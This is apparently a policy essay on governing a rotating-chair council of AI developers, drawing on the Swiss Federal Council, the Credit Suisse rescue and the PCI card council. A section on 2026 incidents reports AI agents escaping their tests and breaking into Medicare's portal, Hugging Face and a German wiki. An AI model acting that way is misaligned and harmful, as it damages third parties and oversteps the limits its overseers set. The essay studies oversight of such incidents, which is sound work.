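The casting vote is usually worth having, but it is less reliable than the index suggests. The paradox cannot arise when members choose between two options, because the extra vote can then only help the chair. Votes among three options can also tie even with all seven members present, for example at 3–3–1. The council would do better to vote on two options at a time, but somebody would then have to decide which two come first.

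### Who decides what comes first

Suppose the same six members vote on two options at a time. Suspension beats restriction by four votes to two, because the sceptics join the chair's pair. Restriction beats a warning and a warning beats suspension, also by four to two each. No option beats both of the others, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. None of these votes is a tie, so the casting vote is not used, but the chair can still influence the result by choosing which two options are voted on first.

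| First vote | The winner then faces | Result if members vote honestly | Result if they vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict or warn | Suspend | Suspend | Warn |
| Suspend or warn | Restrict | Restrict | Suspend |
| Suspend or restrict | Warn | Warn | Restrict |

The option that enters last wins if members vote honestly. But it always loses if they know one another's preferences and think ahead, as *Voting Procedures* (Brams and Fishburn, 2002) shows for three voters with the same pattern of preferences. For example, members might first choose between suspension and a warning, knowing that restriction would beat a warning in the next vote but lose to suspension. They are therefore really choosing between suspension and restriction. The sceptics like restriction least, so they vote for suspension in the first vote, even though they prefer a warning.

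A chair who wants suspension can get it whether members vote honestly or strategically, but needs to know which they will do. If the chair expects honest votes and starts with a vote between restriction and a warning, strategic voting will lead to a warning, the chair's worst outcome.

If the members are ranking a longer list, such as which risks to work on first, the chair may not need to know as much about their preferences. According to Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, a chair who only chooses the order of the paired votes can do as well as one who knows everybody's preferences, assuming members vote honestly. One such method is insertion sort, which places items one at a time into an existing ranking. Chairs seem willing to use this power. In a laboratory experiment that Fischbacher and Schudy report in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting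 Decisions*, chairs arranged the order of proposals in their own favour.

If any member can add an item to the agenda, as Swiss ministers can, the chair cannot end the voting once its preferred measure has won. If the chair obtains a suspension, the moderates or the sceptics can propose replacing it with a warning and win by four votes to two. This limits the chair's power, but another member could then propose restriction and win too. The council would therefore need a rule against reopening a decision without new evidence. It would also have to fix the order of votes in advance, perhaps starting with the strictest measure, because otherwise the chair could choose the order and rely on the rule to protect the result.

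Adding items works better when the options lie on a scale and members prefer options closer to their ideal. Suppose the council must decide how many days before release a developer has to hand over a model for testing. There is currently no requirement. The seven members' ideal periods are 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 days, and the chair is the member who wants 60. If only the chair can make a proposal, and the others must accept it or keep the present rule, the chair should propose 59 days. The member whose ideal is 30 slightly prefers 59 days to no requirement and supplies the fourth vote.

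The higher the threshold, the less the chair can gain this way. If the proposal needs five votes, the chair also has to satisfy the member whose ideal is 20 days, and the most it can get is 39 days. If it needs six, the most is 19, and under unanimity the present rule stays. Tsebelis (2002) argues more generally in *Veto Players* that control of the agenda is worth less when the status quo is harder to change. Abolishing vetoes therefore makes control of the agenda more valuable, because it makes the status quo easier to change.

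An open agenda removes most of this advantage. Even after the council has adopted 59 days, any member can put 30 days on the next agenda and win by five votes to two. No other period can then beat 30 by simple majority, because four members prefer 30 days to anything longer and four prefer it to anything shorter. The chair keeps its extra 29 days only until the next meeting, so the other members need the right to call a meeting.

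## Why do seven Swiss ministers accept being outvoted?

A Swiss president cannot force an outvoted colleague to cooperate, but the colleague must still carry out the decision and defend it in public, and usually does. In 2023 the Federal Council campaigned for a law to make Switzerland climate-neutral by 2050. The environment minister, Albert Rösti, had past ties to the oil industry and had once led the right-wing Swiss People's Party, which opposed the law. He backed the law in public and is now implementing it, according to Swissinfo's *‘One for all, all for one’*. A year later the interior minister, Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, led the government's campaign against a pension rise that was very popular in her own Social Democratic Party.

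Adrian Vatter, a political scientist at the University of Bern who wrote the first comprehensive study of the council, calls it the most stable government in the world, perhaps alongside the American presidency. Yet he thinks it "really shouldn't work at all". In the uniAKTUELL interview *The Federal Council* (2025), he points out that it has no head of government, no common programme and no guaranteed majority in parliament.

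Similar governments elsewhere did not last, including those of France from 1795 to 1799, Uruguay from 1952 to 1967 and Cyprus from 1960 to 1963 (Vatter 2019, *Der Bundesrat zwischen Polarisierung und Kollegialität*). These countries had other troubles, but their short experiments suggest that equal members without a boss need something more to hold them together.

### One parliament elects all seven

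According to the Swiss Parliament, its two chambers sit together to elect all seven ministers by secret ballot. No party has a majority there, so every candidate needs votes from rival parties. Ministers who ignored the council's decisions would need those rivals' votes again to be re-elected.

Officials used a related argument against letting the public elect the ministers. In a 2012 text on Fedlex, the government's law portal, they warned of fruitless conflicts between government and parliament, and doubted that voters could balance party, language, region and sex as well as parliament does. Three attempts to introduce popular election have failed, according to Swissinfo's *How to make the Federal Council more weatherproof*, which summarises Vatter's 2020 book.

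A minister who loses a vote keeps the job, because parliament cannot dismiss ministers during their four-year term. It can refuse to re-elect them but almost never does, and since 1848 ministers have served for more than ten years on average. Rösti could therefore disappoint his party without losing his department. Kaspar Villiger, a minister from 1989 to 2003, wrote that ministers can "afford to be unpopular" if this serves the country. A developer's representative would have no such protection. Google, for example, could replace its representative the day after a vote to delay a Google model.

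The large parties share the seats under an informal agreement known as the magic formula. From 1959 to 2003, the Radicals, Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had two seats each and the People's Party had one. In 2003 the People's Party, by then the largest party in the lower chamber, took a seat from the Christian Democrats. Sharing seats gives each large party a reason to keep the council working, because a party that loses on pensions still has ministers who may win on transport. But the formula took 44 years to change, whereas the ranking of AI developers can change within months.

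### What a minister gains by giving way

Voters can overturn what the ministers and parliament agree on. If opponents of a new law collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days, the country votes on it. Four ministers who push through a bill that a large party hates may therefore see voters reject it two years later. They are safer giving the other three something they can recommend to their own supporters.

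The threat of a referendum seems to produce less agreement among the parties than it once did. In Vatter's figures for 1941 to 2019, the share of national votes in which all governing parties made the same recommendation fell from 85 per cent to 15 per cent. The ministers have nevertheless kept defending their joint decisions. Vatter (2016) describes a similar split in the country as a whole, where power-sharing institutions survive but politicians increasingly treat one another as opponents. This is fairly encouraging for a council of competitors, because it suggests that the members' organisations do not have to be on good terms for it to work.

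Ministers also need each other's votes. Each of them regularly brings proposals that at least three colleagues must support. A minister who sabotages a colleague's reform will probably need that colleague's help soon afterwards. Because ministers serve for about ten years, their colleagues have time to return favours or retaliate.

The public judges ministers mainly as heads of their departments, and ministers rely on their officials' knowledge and loyalty. As a result, Vatter argues, they tend not to interfere in one another's business. Pascal Sciarini, a political scientist at the University of Geneva, told Swissinfo that the seven departments now cover so much that ministers have little time to weigh in on their colleagues' ideas. Ministers may therefore sometimes accept being outvoted out of a lack of interest, because they have little reason to fight a proposal they haven't studied closely.

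Developers could not rely on this kind of indifference. A rule on testing affects all seven companies' main products, so each company would read every proposal carefully.

### Closed doors and permanent staff

Secrecy makes it easier for ministers to give way, because the minutes of the council's meetings stay closed for 30 years and a minister can make a concession without their party knowing exactly who gave up what. But ministers and their staff leak, and Vatter thinks the media increasingly turn confidential disagreements into public ones. It is hard to tell whether breaches have become more common, since Swissinfo was already describing collegiality as strained in 2006.

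Permanent staff make it harder for a defeated minister to undermine a decision quietly. The Chancellery checks on the departments, and the officials who carry out decisions have careers that outlast any minister. Vatter describes these officials as relatively efficient and not corrupt. In a seven-developer council, employees of the companies that had argued about a decision would carry it out.

How much each condition contributes is partly guesswork. Researchers can count years in office and compare party recommendations, but there is only one Federal Council, and most of these conditions have existed together for decades. Researchers cannot suspend one of them, such as the referendum, to measure its effect. The secrecy that helps ministers also makes the council hard to study. In the University of Bern's *Focus on the Federal Council*, Vatter says it is hard to learn what happens in the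 meeting room because sitting ministers will not talk about it. He has relied partly on conversations with around twenty former ministers. Villiger, a retired minister who has written about the job, remembers a "group feeling" and "the sense of a common destiny". He may be right, but former members of a select group often remember it fondly, which may color their accounts.

### Merz in Tripoli

These conditions work best when the ministers are in the same room, but the president, who represents them abroad, is often elsewhere. In August 2009 the president was Hans-Rudolf Merz, the finance minister, and Switzerland was in a dispute with Libya. Geneva police had arrested Hannibal Gaddafi, a son of the Libyan leader, in July 2008 on accusations of mistreating his household staff, and Libya had then stopped two Swiss businessmen from leaving the country.

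The fullest account of what Merz did is *Verhalten der Bundesbehörden in der diplomatischen Krise zwischen der Schweiz und Libyen* (2010), by GPK-S, the upper-chamber committee that oversees the government. After the president of the United Arab Emirates offered to help Merz as a mediator, the ministers agreed in discussion on 17 June 2009 that Merz, as Swiss president, should take up the matter. Their written decision mentioned no mandate. The council later called the mandate informal, and Merz told the committee it had not been clear who had the final say.

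On 19 August Merz told his colleagues that he did not intend to go to Libya for the time being. That evening the Libyan prime minister phoned and urged him to come the next day, before Ramadan began. Merz decided to go and did not tell the council or the foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey. In Tripoli he signed an agreement in Switzerland's name that provided for an arbitration tribunal and an official apology for the "unjustified and unnecessary arrest". He later explained that he had not called his colleagues before signing because this would have complicated matters and endangered the deal.

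The Swiss Federal Council's press release that day, *Bilateral relations between Switzerland and Libya restored* (2009), announced that the two men could leave within days. But Swissinfo's *Cabinet under fire over handling of Libya crisis* reported that one received an exit visa only in February 2010 and the other came home in June, after Spain, Italy and the European Union had become involved.

Merz's colleagues could correct only part of this. On 26 August they took note of the agreement but deliberately did not approve it, though they had to accept that it bound Switzerland internationally. They put the foreign ministry in charge of implementing it, with a task force from five departments. Merz then tried to have the record of their decision changed to say they had approved the agreement, but the Chancellery refused. If the Chancellery had worked for the president, he might well have succeeded.

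GPK-S concluded that Merz had clearly exceeded his powers. It also blamed the other ministers, who had never defined what he was allowed to do, and noted distrust within the council from late August. It recommended that the council agree on responsibilities, cooperation and staff support whenever it gives the president business from another department. Merz stayed in office for another year because the job security that lets ministers accept being outvoted also protects a minister who ignores the others.

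A developer council could have the same problem if its chair promised a government that all seven companies would delay their next models. The other six could disown the promise the following week, but by then the government might have announced it. The members would need to tell governments in advance that nothing the chair signs binds them without a recorded vote.

### Keller-Sutter's telephone call

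Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, was president in 2025, when the United States threatened Switzerland with a 31 per cent tariff. Her mandate was much clearer than Merz's. On 25 June the council instructed her department and Guy Parmelin's economics department to continue talks towards a non-binding memorandum, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council discusses the status of discussions on US tariffs* (2025). On 4 July Bern approved a negotiating position that accepted a 10 per cent tariff, the Financial Times' *‘Knives out’* reported.

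She spoke to Donald Trump on the evening of 31 July, ten hours before his new tariffs were due to begin, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Tariff Deal Push Hits Roadblock in Heated Trump Call*. People familiar with the half-hour call told the Financial Times that Trump rejected a 10 per cent rate from the start and talked only about America's $39 billion trade deficit with Switzerland. Washington then announced a 39 per cent tariff. The Swiss Federal Council said this would affect nearly 60 per cent of Swiss exports to the United States, while the European Union and Japan would pay 15 per cent.

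The Swiss press blamed Keller-Sutter, but accounts differ even on who wanted the call. SonntagsZeitung (2025) reported that she had pressed for it. Swissinfo's *Trump made direct financial demands during call with Swiss president* summarised a competing newspaper's report, whose sources said the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had initiated it.

Another president might not have done any better than Keller-Sutter. Any Swiss president would have had to answer for the same trade deficit, and Greer denied that the two sides had ever settled on a text, although Trump said in January 2026 that he had raised the duty because "she just rubbed me the wrong way" (Bloomberg, 2026). A precise mandate kept Keller-Sutter from giving away too much, but it could not make Trump accept what she was allowed to offer.

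The president had signed nothing, so her colleagues had no agreement to disown. They held an extraordinary meeting on 4 August, and the next day she flew to Washington with Vice-President Parmelin, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *US tariffs* (2025). The council prepared a better offer and decided against countermeasures. Although it could change its position within days, a vote would not repair the president's relationship with Trump.

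The US later lowered the tariff in return for investment promises and other concessions. In *Der erpresste Zoll-Deal*, a critical analysis for the campaign group Public Eye, Abebe and Hachfeld (2026) argue that the council's only remaining task was to formally conclude a humiliating joint declaration. Schmid and Aebi (2026) report in *Bundesrat will im Zollstreit mit den USA weiterverhandeln* that the council wanted to keep negotiating even after the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs in February 2026. By then Parmelin was president. On a visit that economiesuisse's *US-Zölle* (2026) reported in June, he handed Greer a declaration of the whole council's intentions.

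Parmelin was already familiar with the talks when he took over, because he had helped lead them as vice-president. A developer council could copy this by sending next year's chair to important meetings along with the current one. Governments would then already know the new chair, and a second person would have heard whatever the previous chair promised.

### Would a stronger president help?

Many Swiss critics would like more leadership. Vatter, in a book quoted in Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Executive Capacity*, finds that the council "usually fails" to produce coherent plans with clear priorities. In his view it muddles through well in good times but lacks ideas in difficult ones, as in its policy on Europe since 1992. A one-year president can do little about this. The political analyst Michael Hermann adds that collective government can create a "responsibility deficit", because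 the public does not know whom to blame for a joint decision.

A longer presidency is the obvious remedy, and it has come close to being adopted. In March 2003 the upper chamber voted for a two-year term with a small staff, though it refused to allow consecutive terms. The Federal Council had objected out of concern for collegiality, according to Hirter (2003). The idea returned around 2010 and attracted more support than other proposals on ministers' terms, such as an eight-year limit on time in office, according to the yearbook Année Politique Suisse.

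Supporters of expanding the council from seven ministers to nine wanted to spread the work and represent the language regions better. The lower chamber backed the plan by 109 votes to 72, according to Année Politique Suisse, but it failed in the upper chamber. Vatter also opposes it, arguing that more members need more coordination and that a group without a hierarchy stops working beyond a certain size. Sciarini thinks it is "hard enough to maintain collegiality with seven".

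Neither reform is in force in 2026, although Vatter said in 2025 that the nine-member plan might return. He would prefer a larger presidential department, like those in the cantons of Vaud and Basel-City, and a written agreement on priorities among the governing parties. He also wants parliament to elect the ministers from competing lists instead of one by one. Even modest changes can fail, because they may go to a referendum. In 1996 voters rejected a law that would have allowed each department up to three state secretaries to ease its minister's workload.

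Defenders of the present system point to its stability. Switzerland had only 121 ministers between 1848 and 2022, whereas Italy had sworn in about 1,300 since 1946, according to Swissinfo's *The strengths of a ‘weak’ Swiss government*. A University of Bern study attributes this stability partly to the public's high trust in the council, though people may also trust a government because it is stable. Swissinfo has since reported that, for the first time, more people distrust the government than trust it. Villiger argues that serious political and economic crashes become more likely when nobody controls the executive. Sciarini sees no conflict between leadership and collegiality. He argues that if the seven agreed on a clear public position on Europe, all of them could promote it.

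Stability is worth less to a safety council than to the Swiss government, because AI can change between two meetings. The complaint about weak planning would therefore be more serious for the council. Vatter's presidential department seems the easiest Swiss proposal to adapt, because developers could fund a larger permanent staff without giving the chair a longer term or another vote.

They would find it much harder to reproduce the conditions that make Swiss ministers accept defeat.

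| Condition in Switzerland | Among AI developers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One parliament elects all members | Absent | Each company would choose its own representative. |
| Members keep their seats during the term | Absent | A company could replace a representative who voted against its interests. |
| The parties agree on how to share the seats | Partly present | Seven companies could agree on one seat each, but an eighth could soon overtake one of them. |
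| The threat of a referendum rewards compromise | Partly present | Congress could impose stricter rules if the companies fail to agree, but they can also lobby against those rules. |
| Members need colleagues' votes for their own proposals | Partly present | A company would need votes for common rules, but not for most of its own business. |
| Members deliberate in confidence | Partly present | Contracts can protect secrets, but the listeners would be competitors. |
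| A permanent chancellery serves every chair | Partly present | The Frontier Model Forum has an executive director but no power to check that members comply. |
| A common administration carries out decisions | Absent | Each company's own employees would have to apply the rules to its models. |

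## Could a rotating chair hold emergency authority?

When an AI system is breaking into somebody else's computers, someone has to be able to act within hours, without waiting for the developers' next scheduled meeting. On the seven-developer council, the chair would have this power, and the chair's measures would stand until the members could vote. The Swiss president has a similar power under Article 26 of the GAOA.

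### What Article 26 allows

In urgent cases, the Swiss president orders precautionary measures. The English translation of the Federal Assembly's Act says the president "may" do this, but the German text has no equivalent word, so one could read it as a duty to act.

The president also decides in the council's place if even an extraordinary meeting cannot be arranged. This should be rare, because Article 16 lets the president depart from the usual procedure for calling and running meetings when a matter is urgent, and four ministers are enough for a decision. A president who can bring three colleagues together therefore has no grounds for deciding alone.

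In both cases the president must submit the decision to the council for approval afterwards. Article 26 does not define an urgent case, list the permitted measures or set a deadline for seeking approval. Later approval protects the council only if it can still undo what the president did, and Merz's colleagues could not undo what he did in Tripoli.

Documented cases of a president using Article 26 are hard to find. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Aide-mémoire* (2014) explains most of the president's tasks, but its entry on presidential decisions only cites the article and gives no example. Presidents may rarely have needed the power, or they may have used it without the public knowing, since the council's discussions are secret.

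The developers could copy the power to order precautionary measures but not the power to decide in the council's place. Seven companies can nearly always get their representatives or deputies onto a call within a day or two, so the chair only has to stop things from getting worse until then.

### Powers that belong to all seven ministers

Switzerland's stronger emergency powers belong to the whole Federal Council. Under Article 7d of the GAOA, the council can issue an emergency ordinance, which has the force of law, against a serious threat to public order or security. The ordinance lapses after six months unless the council has sent parliament a bill to give it a basis in ordinary law or replace it. It also lapses if parliament rejects the bill. Under Article 7c, the council can issue ordinances to protect the country's interests for up to four years, and can extend them once.

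Article 7e covers emergency rulings, which apply to a particular case. The Swiss Federal Council must tell the responsible body of parliament within 24 hours of making one. A 2010 law on safeguarding democracy introduced the article, according to the Swiss Federal Assembly's notes. In a report on emergency law, the Federal Council calls its duty to inform parliament, the cantons and the public centrally important in a crisis, because people have to understand emergency measures to carry them out.

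A developer council would have no parliament to reject its measures. It could agree to report each measure to a government body such as CAISI within 24 hours, but CAISI could not overrule the council unless the members or the law gave it that power. Each measure would therefore need an expiry date from the start, set much sooner than six months.

### Five days in March 2023

The rescue of Credit Suisse shows how fast the seven ministers can act together. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) gives a day-by-day account. On 15 March 2023 the chairman of the Saudi National Bank, a large shareholder, said his bank would invest no more in Credit Suisse. The share price fell and customers withdrew more money. The authorities' steering committee met at noon. By four o'clock Keller-Sutter, already finance minister,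 was in Zurich with the heads of the central bank and the financial regulator, talking to UBS, the rival bank they wanted as a buyer.

Keller-Sutter asked for an extraordinary meeting of the Federal Council, and the ministers met early the next afternoon. They adopted an emergency ordinance to support state-backed loans, and it came into force at seven that evening. The ministers met almost every day until Sunday 19 March, and the regulator, the central bank, UBS and Credit Suisse regularly attended. That Sunday the two banks agreed to merge, and a parliamentary delegation approved guarantees of 109 billion francs before six in the evening.

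The president that year was Alain Berset, the interior minister. In the committee's English summary, he appears only at the closing press conference. Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, led because the matter belonged to her department, and the council could meet within about a day, so it had no apparent need for a presidential decision. On a developer council, too, the chair's emergency powers would matter mainly in the first day or two. But the member who knew most about an AI accident would usually be the company that had caused it, whereas Keller-Sutter had not run Credit Suisse.

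The ministers lacked information more than authority. The full council first heard of the bank's critical state in August 2022, and only in summary. In October customers withdrew over 100 billion francs. An extraordinary meeting planned for 4 November was cancelled two days before on the initiative of Ueli Maurer, then finance minister, who told his colleagues that things had calmed down. Maurer briefed them orally that autumn because he feared leaks. According to bluewin's *What you need to know about the PUK report*, the committee found that he had not fully met his legal duty to inform them, and wondered why the other six had not asked more questions.

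A change of minister mid-crisis made this worse. Maurer left at the end of 2022. He told his successor, Keller-Sutter, on 19 December and again by phone around Christmas that the bank was stable. But on 28 December the head of the regulator warned the head of the central bank that Credit Suisse was in extremely dire condition. The ministers received their first documents on the subject on 1 February. They didn't hear what each rescue option might cost until 18 March, the day before they had to choose.

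The committee nevertheless judged the rescue appropriate. It adopted its report unanimously and, according to the press release of the Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024), found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis. A council that changed its chair every January would risk a bad handover each time. The outgoing chair should have to give the successor a written list of open incidents, and the permanent staff should check it.

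### What could a chair have known in 2026?

Two incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In June, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The June date comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The July date comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

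| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a chair could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. | A first warning, if OpenAI had reported it |
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal. | Probably nothing, as OpenAI seems not to have noticed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but staff let the evaluation continue. | A second warning, if OpenAI had reported it |
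| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. | At most that an unknown attacker was at work |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. | That someone had attacked, but not who |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI employees began to see signs that an agent had escaped its test. | OpenAI's likely involvement, if OpenAI had reported its suspicion |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. | What OpenAI told the public |
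| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach. | The breach, if OpenAI had reported it |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare. | The same |

A chair could have acted at two points before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if OpenAI had reported unconfirmed suspicions. A request on 27 June to stop the evaluation would have come twelve days before the attack began. OpenAI conceded in a later technical report, which Axios summarised, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

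Even so, a chair might not have asked for a halt in June. OpenAI's on-call staff had direct access to the evaluation and decided it did not need to stop. A chair from another company, working from a short report, would probably not have overruled them.

An alert to the other developers would have been easier to justify, and perhaps more useful. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during tests. If a chair had relayed OpenAI's warning in June, both companies would have had a reason to check their tests sooner.

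A chair could have helped Hugging Face once the attack was under way. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, and the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Forlini learned that the blocked models were Anthropic's only from a report Hugging Face published two weeks later. A chair with an emergency contact at every developer could have asked Anthropic within the hour to give a verified victim suitable access.

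OpenAI noticed its agents' involvement only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters investigation that Paganini (2026) summarised. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face about ten days after the intrusion. No chair could have ordered OpenAI to stop the attack, because neither the chair nor OpenAI would have known that OpenAI's agents were involved.

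In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the breach and the email to Australia. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, so a chair could have shortened only the remaining 29 or more. OpenAI found the breach through a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which required old records. This is a good reason to let a chair order companies to preserve their records.

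The Australian side was also slow to act on the warning. OpenAI had emailed an address for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports the government's anger at the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. A council could at least keep an up-to-date list of the right people to call in each government.

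Nothing would have helped if a company had decided to keep quiet. Nolan (2026) describes another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

### An emergency rule for the developers

The following rule would give the chair enough power for the first days of an incident and little beyond that.

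1. A developer that suspects one of its systems has escaped its permitted limits reports this within 24 hours to the chair, the vice-chair and the council's permanent office. Victims, outside researchers and governments can report incidents too.
2. The chair may immediately alert the other members and order any of them to preserve records.
3. The chair may ask the company concerned to pause a test, a training run or a planned release.
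4. Each of these measures lapses after 72 hours, and the chair cannot renew it on the same facts.
5. The council meets within those 72 hours, whether or not the chair has done anything. The company concerned does not vote, and at least four of the other six must vote to extend a measure.
6. If the chair's own company is involved, or might be, the vice-chair takes over automatically.

Suspicion has to be enough to trigger a report, because the dates in 2026 show how long a company can take to become certain. This will produce many false alarms, so the permanent office would have to sort the reports, and the chair should normally begin with a confidential alert. A developer that expected headlines after every report would find reasons not to be suspicious. Credit Suisse held back from drawing on emergency loans three times in late 2022, partly because it would have had to disclose them.

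The chair can order an alert and require companies to preserve records, but can only request a pause. Preserving records costs a company little and discloses nothing if the records stay on its own computers. A pause can be very expensive, and how far a request binds the company would depend on the contract or law behind it. The company should at least have to answer within a few hours and give its reasons in writing. In the Credit Suisse case, the authorities kept no minutes of their steering committee's meetings from 17 to 19 March, and the investigators later found some decisions hard to trace.

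An automatic handover to the vice-chair works only if somebody knows that the chair's company is involved. Suppose OpenAI had been chairing the council on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in. OpenAI would have led the response to its own agents' attack for at least two days without realising it.

When nobody knows who is responsible for an emergency, the permanent office should coordinate the response until each developer has checked its own systems and reported back. The chair's company should check and report first.

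Several developers may also be in trouble at once, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were in the summer of 2026. If all three had to withdraw from every decision about the incidents, four members would remain, and each of them could block an extension. The council should decide each company's case separately, so that a developer withdraws only from its own. But companies awaiting judgement on similar accidents might then judge each other leniently.

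### A false alarm before a rival's release

Suppose Meta is chairing and OpenAI plans to release a model on Thursday morning. At noon on Tuesday, Meta's representative hears that one of OpenAI's agents has left its test environment, and asks OpenAI to hold the release. On Wednesday it emerges that an OpenAI engineer had given the agent permission. If the members meet that evening and refuse to extend the pause, the pause should end at once, and OpenAI can still release the model on schedule. If they cannot meet before the deadline, the release slips to Friday noon.

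A delay of a day or so could matter if Meta released a competing model on the Thursday, even though it is short compared with the testing period of up to 30 days in Hassabis's plan. The council could bar the chair's company from releasing a competing model during a pause. Meta would then gain less from a false alarm, but if its own release were close, it would also have a reason to overlook a real one. It might be better to require the head of the permanent office to confirm that a report meets the trigger before the chair can ask for a pause. The chair should also not be allowed to announce the pause publicly, because customers may remember the accusation longer than the correction.

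Requiring a vote to extend a pause could block most unwarranted extensions while allowing most justified ones. Suppose the chair has asked for a pause and votes to extend it. Each of the other five voting members has a 0.7 probability of judging correctly whether the danger is real, independently of the others. An extension needs four votes, including the chair's. It would pass in 84 per cent of real emergencies and 16 per cent of false alarms. If the rule required five votes, the council would extend only 3 per cent of false alarms, but also only 53 per cent of justified pauses.

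So four votes seem right for a first extension of a week or two, when lifting the pause too early may do more harm than waiting. A longer pause is closer to an ordinary order against a single company, so five votes would be safer. Real results would be worse than these figures, because the members would all rely on the same report, probably from the company under suspicion. Rivals might also vote to extend a pause because it suited them.

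### A real alarm the chair ignores

Suppose Google is chairing when X.ai reports that one of its agents has reached a hospital's computers. Google does nothing, perhaps because it is running a similar test and does not want to set a precedent. The other members could demand a meeting, as Swiss ministers can, but they might not use that right, just as ministers did not press Maurer about Credit Suisse.

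That is why the meeting within 72 hours should take place even if the chair sees no need for it. The vice-chair and the permanent office would have received X.ai's report at the same time as the chair, so Google could not hide it. If the chair had not responded within, say, six hours, the vice-chair could alert the members and ask X.ai to stop the test. Four members could also request a pause without the chair at any time. Google could then have delayed the response by a few hours, which may be too long for the hospital, but could not have prevented it.

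The deputy would work for another competitor and might have the same reasons as the chair to stay silent. The permanent office should be able to send the alert if neither the chair nor the deputy has. An alert doesn't commit anyone to anything, and the office has no products to protect.

### When a government acts instead

The US government has already stopped a developer's models by other means. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

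If a chair had requested the same withdrawal, it would have lapsed on 15 June unless four of Anthropic's six competitors had voted to extend it. The Commerce Department had legal authority and needed no competitor's vote. It also does not sell AI models, so it could not gain customers while Anthropic's were unavailable. The strongest argument for letting a chair act first is that developers may learn of an accident weeks before any government does.

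Unlike postponing a test or a release, withdrawing a model that people already use disrupts the work of customers who have done nothing wrong. The chair should be able to call an immediate meeting about such a model, but only the full council should be able to ask for it to be withdrawn.

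## How have rotating chairs worked in other bodies of rivals?

AI developers lack most of what holds the Swiss council together, so this section looks at bodies whose members are more obviously rivals. Several have rotated the chair, including a council of card companies, a forum of internet platforms, the European Union, the former Yugoslavia and the oil exporters' organisation OPEC.

### Five card companies and one security standard

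In the early 2000s, Visa, Mastercard and their competitors each had their own rules for how shops should protect card details, so a shop that accepted five brands could face five sets of rules. The companies published a common standard in 2004. Two years later, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council to maintain it. They share equally in its ownership and governance, according to the council's *About Us* page, although Visa handles many times as many payments as Discover or the Japanese brand JCB.

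The PCI Security Standards Council (2009) said in a press release that its bylaws rotated the chair among the five card brands every year. Seana Pitt of American Express chaired first, followed by Rob Tourt of Discover in January 2008 and Lib de Veyra of JCB in January 2009. So Visa and Mastercard, the two largest networks, let three smaller competitors go before them. They probably gave up little by waiting, because a committee with a member from each brand sets policy and permanent staff do the daily work.

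The council leaves punishment to its founders, each of which made the common standard part of its own security programme and accepts the assessors that the council approves. Suppose a shoe shop stores card numbers without encrypting them. Visa has a contract with the bank that processes the shop's payments, and the bank has a contract with the shop. Visa can fine the bank, which passes the cost on to the shop. If the shop doesn't fix the problem, it may lose the right to take Visa cards. Visa can do all this without the chair's permission or its competitors' votes.

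The PCI Security Standards Council had 15 standards by the end of 2025 and trained 7,539 people that year, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

It helps that the founding card brands wrote most of these rules for other companies. Merchants, payment processors and makers of card terminals have to change their systems, while the brands mainly benefit. Thieves who break into one shop's computers get the details of customers of all five brands, so all five want the shop to be careful. A brand that relaxed its rules would gain little, because most shops would still have to satisfy the other four.

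AI developers would mostly make rules for themselves. SAFA's plan to set qualifications for outside auditors is closer to what the card companies did, since no developer loses customers when a competitor hires a competent auditor. A vote to delay one member's model has no equivalent in the PCI council's work.

### What the shops think of it

Retailers have complained for years that they pay for rules that card companies write. In 2016 the National Retail Federation, which represents American shops, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the council. The federation raised antitrust concerns and argued that a body owned by the card companies was not a proper standards organisation.

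Critics also doubt that meeting the standard makes a company safe. Heartland Payment Systems, a large American processor, had passed its assessment before intruders stole data on more than 100 million cards in 2008. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors, and a Visa executive said that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of a breach. That defence makes the standard nearly impossible to fault, because a company loses its compliant status after a breach. AI developers could be tempted to defend their own standard the same way after an accident.

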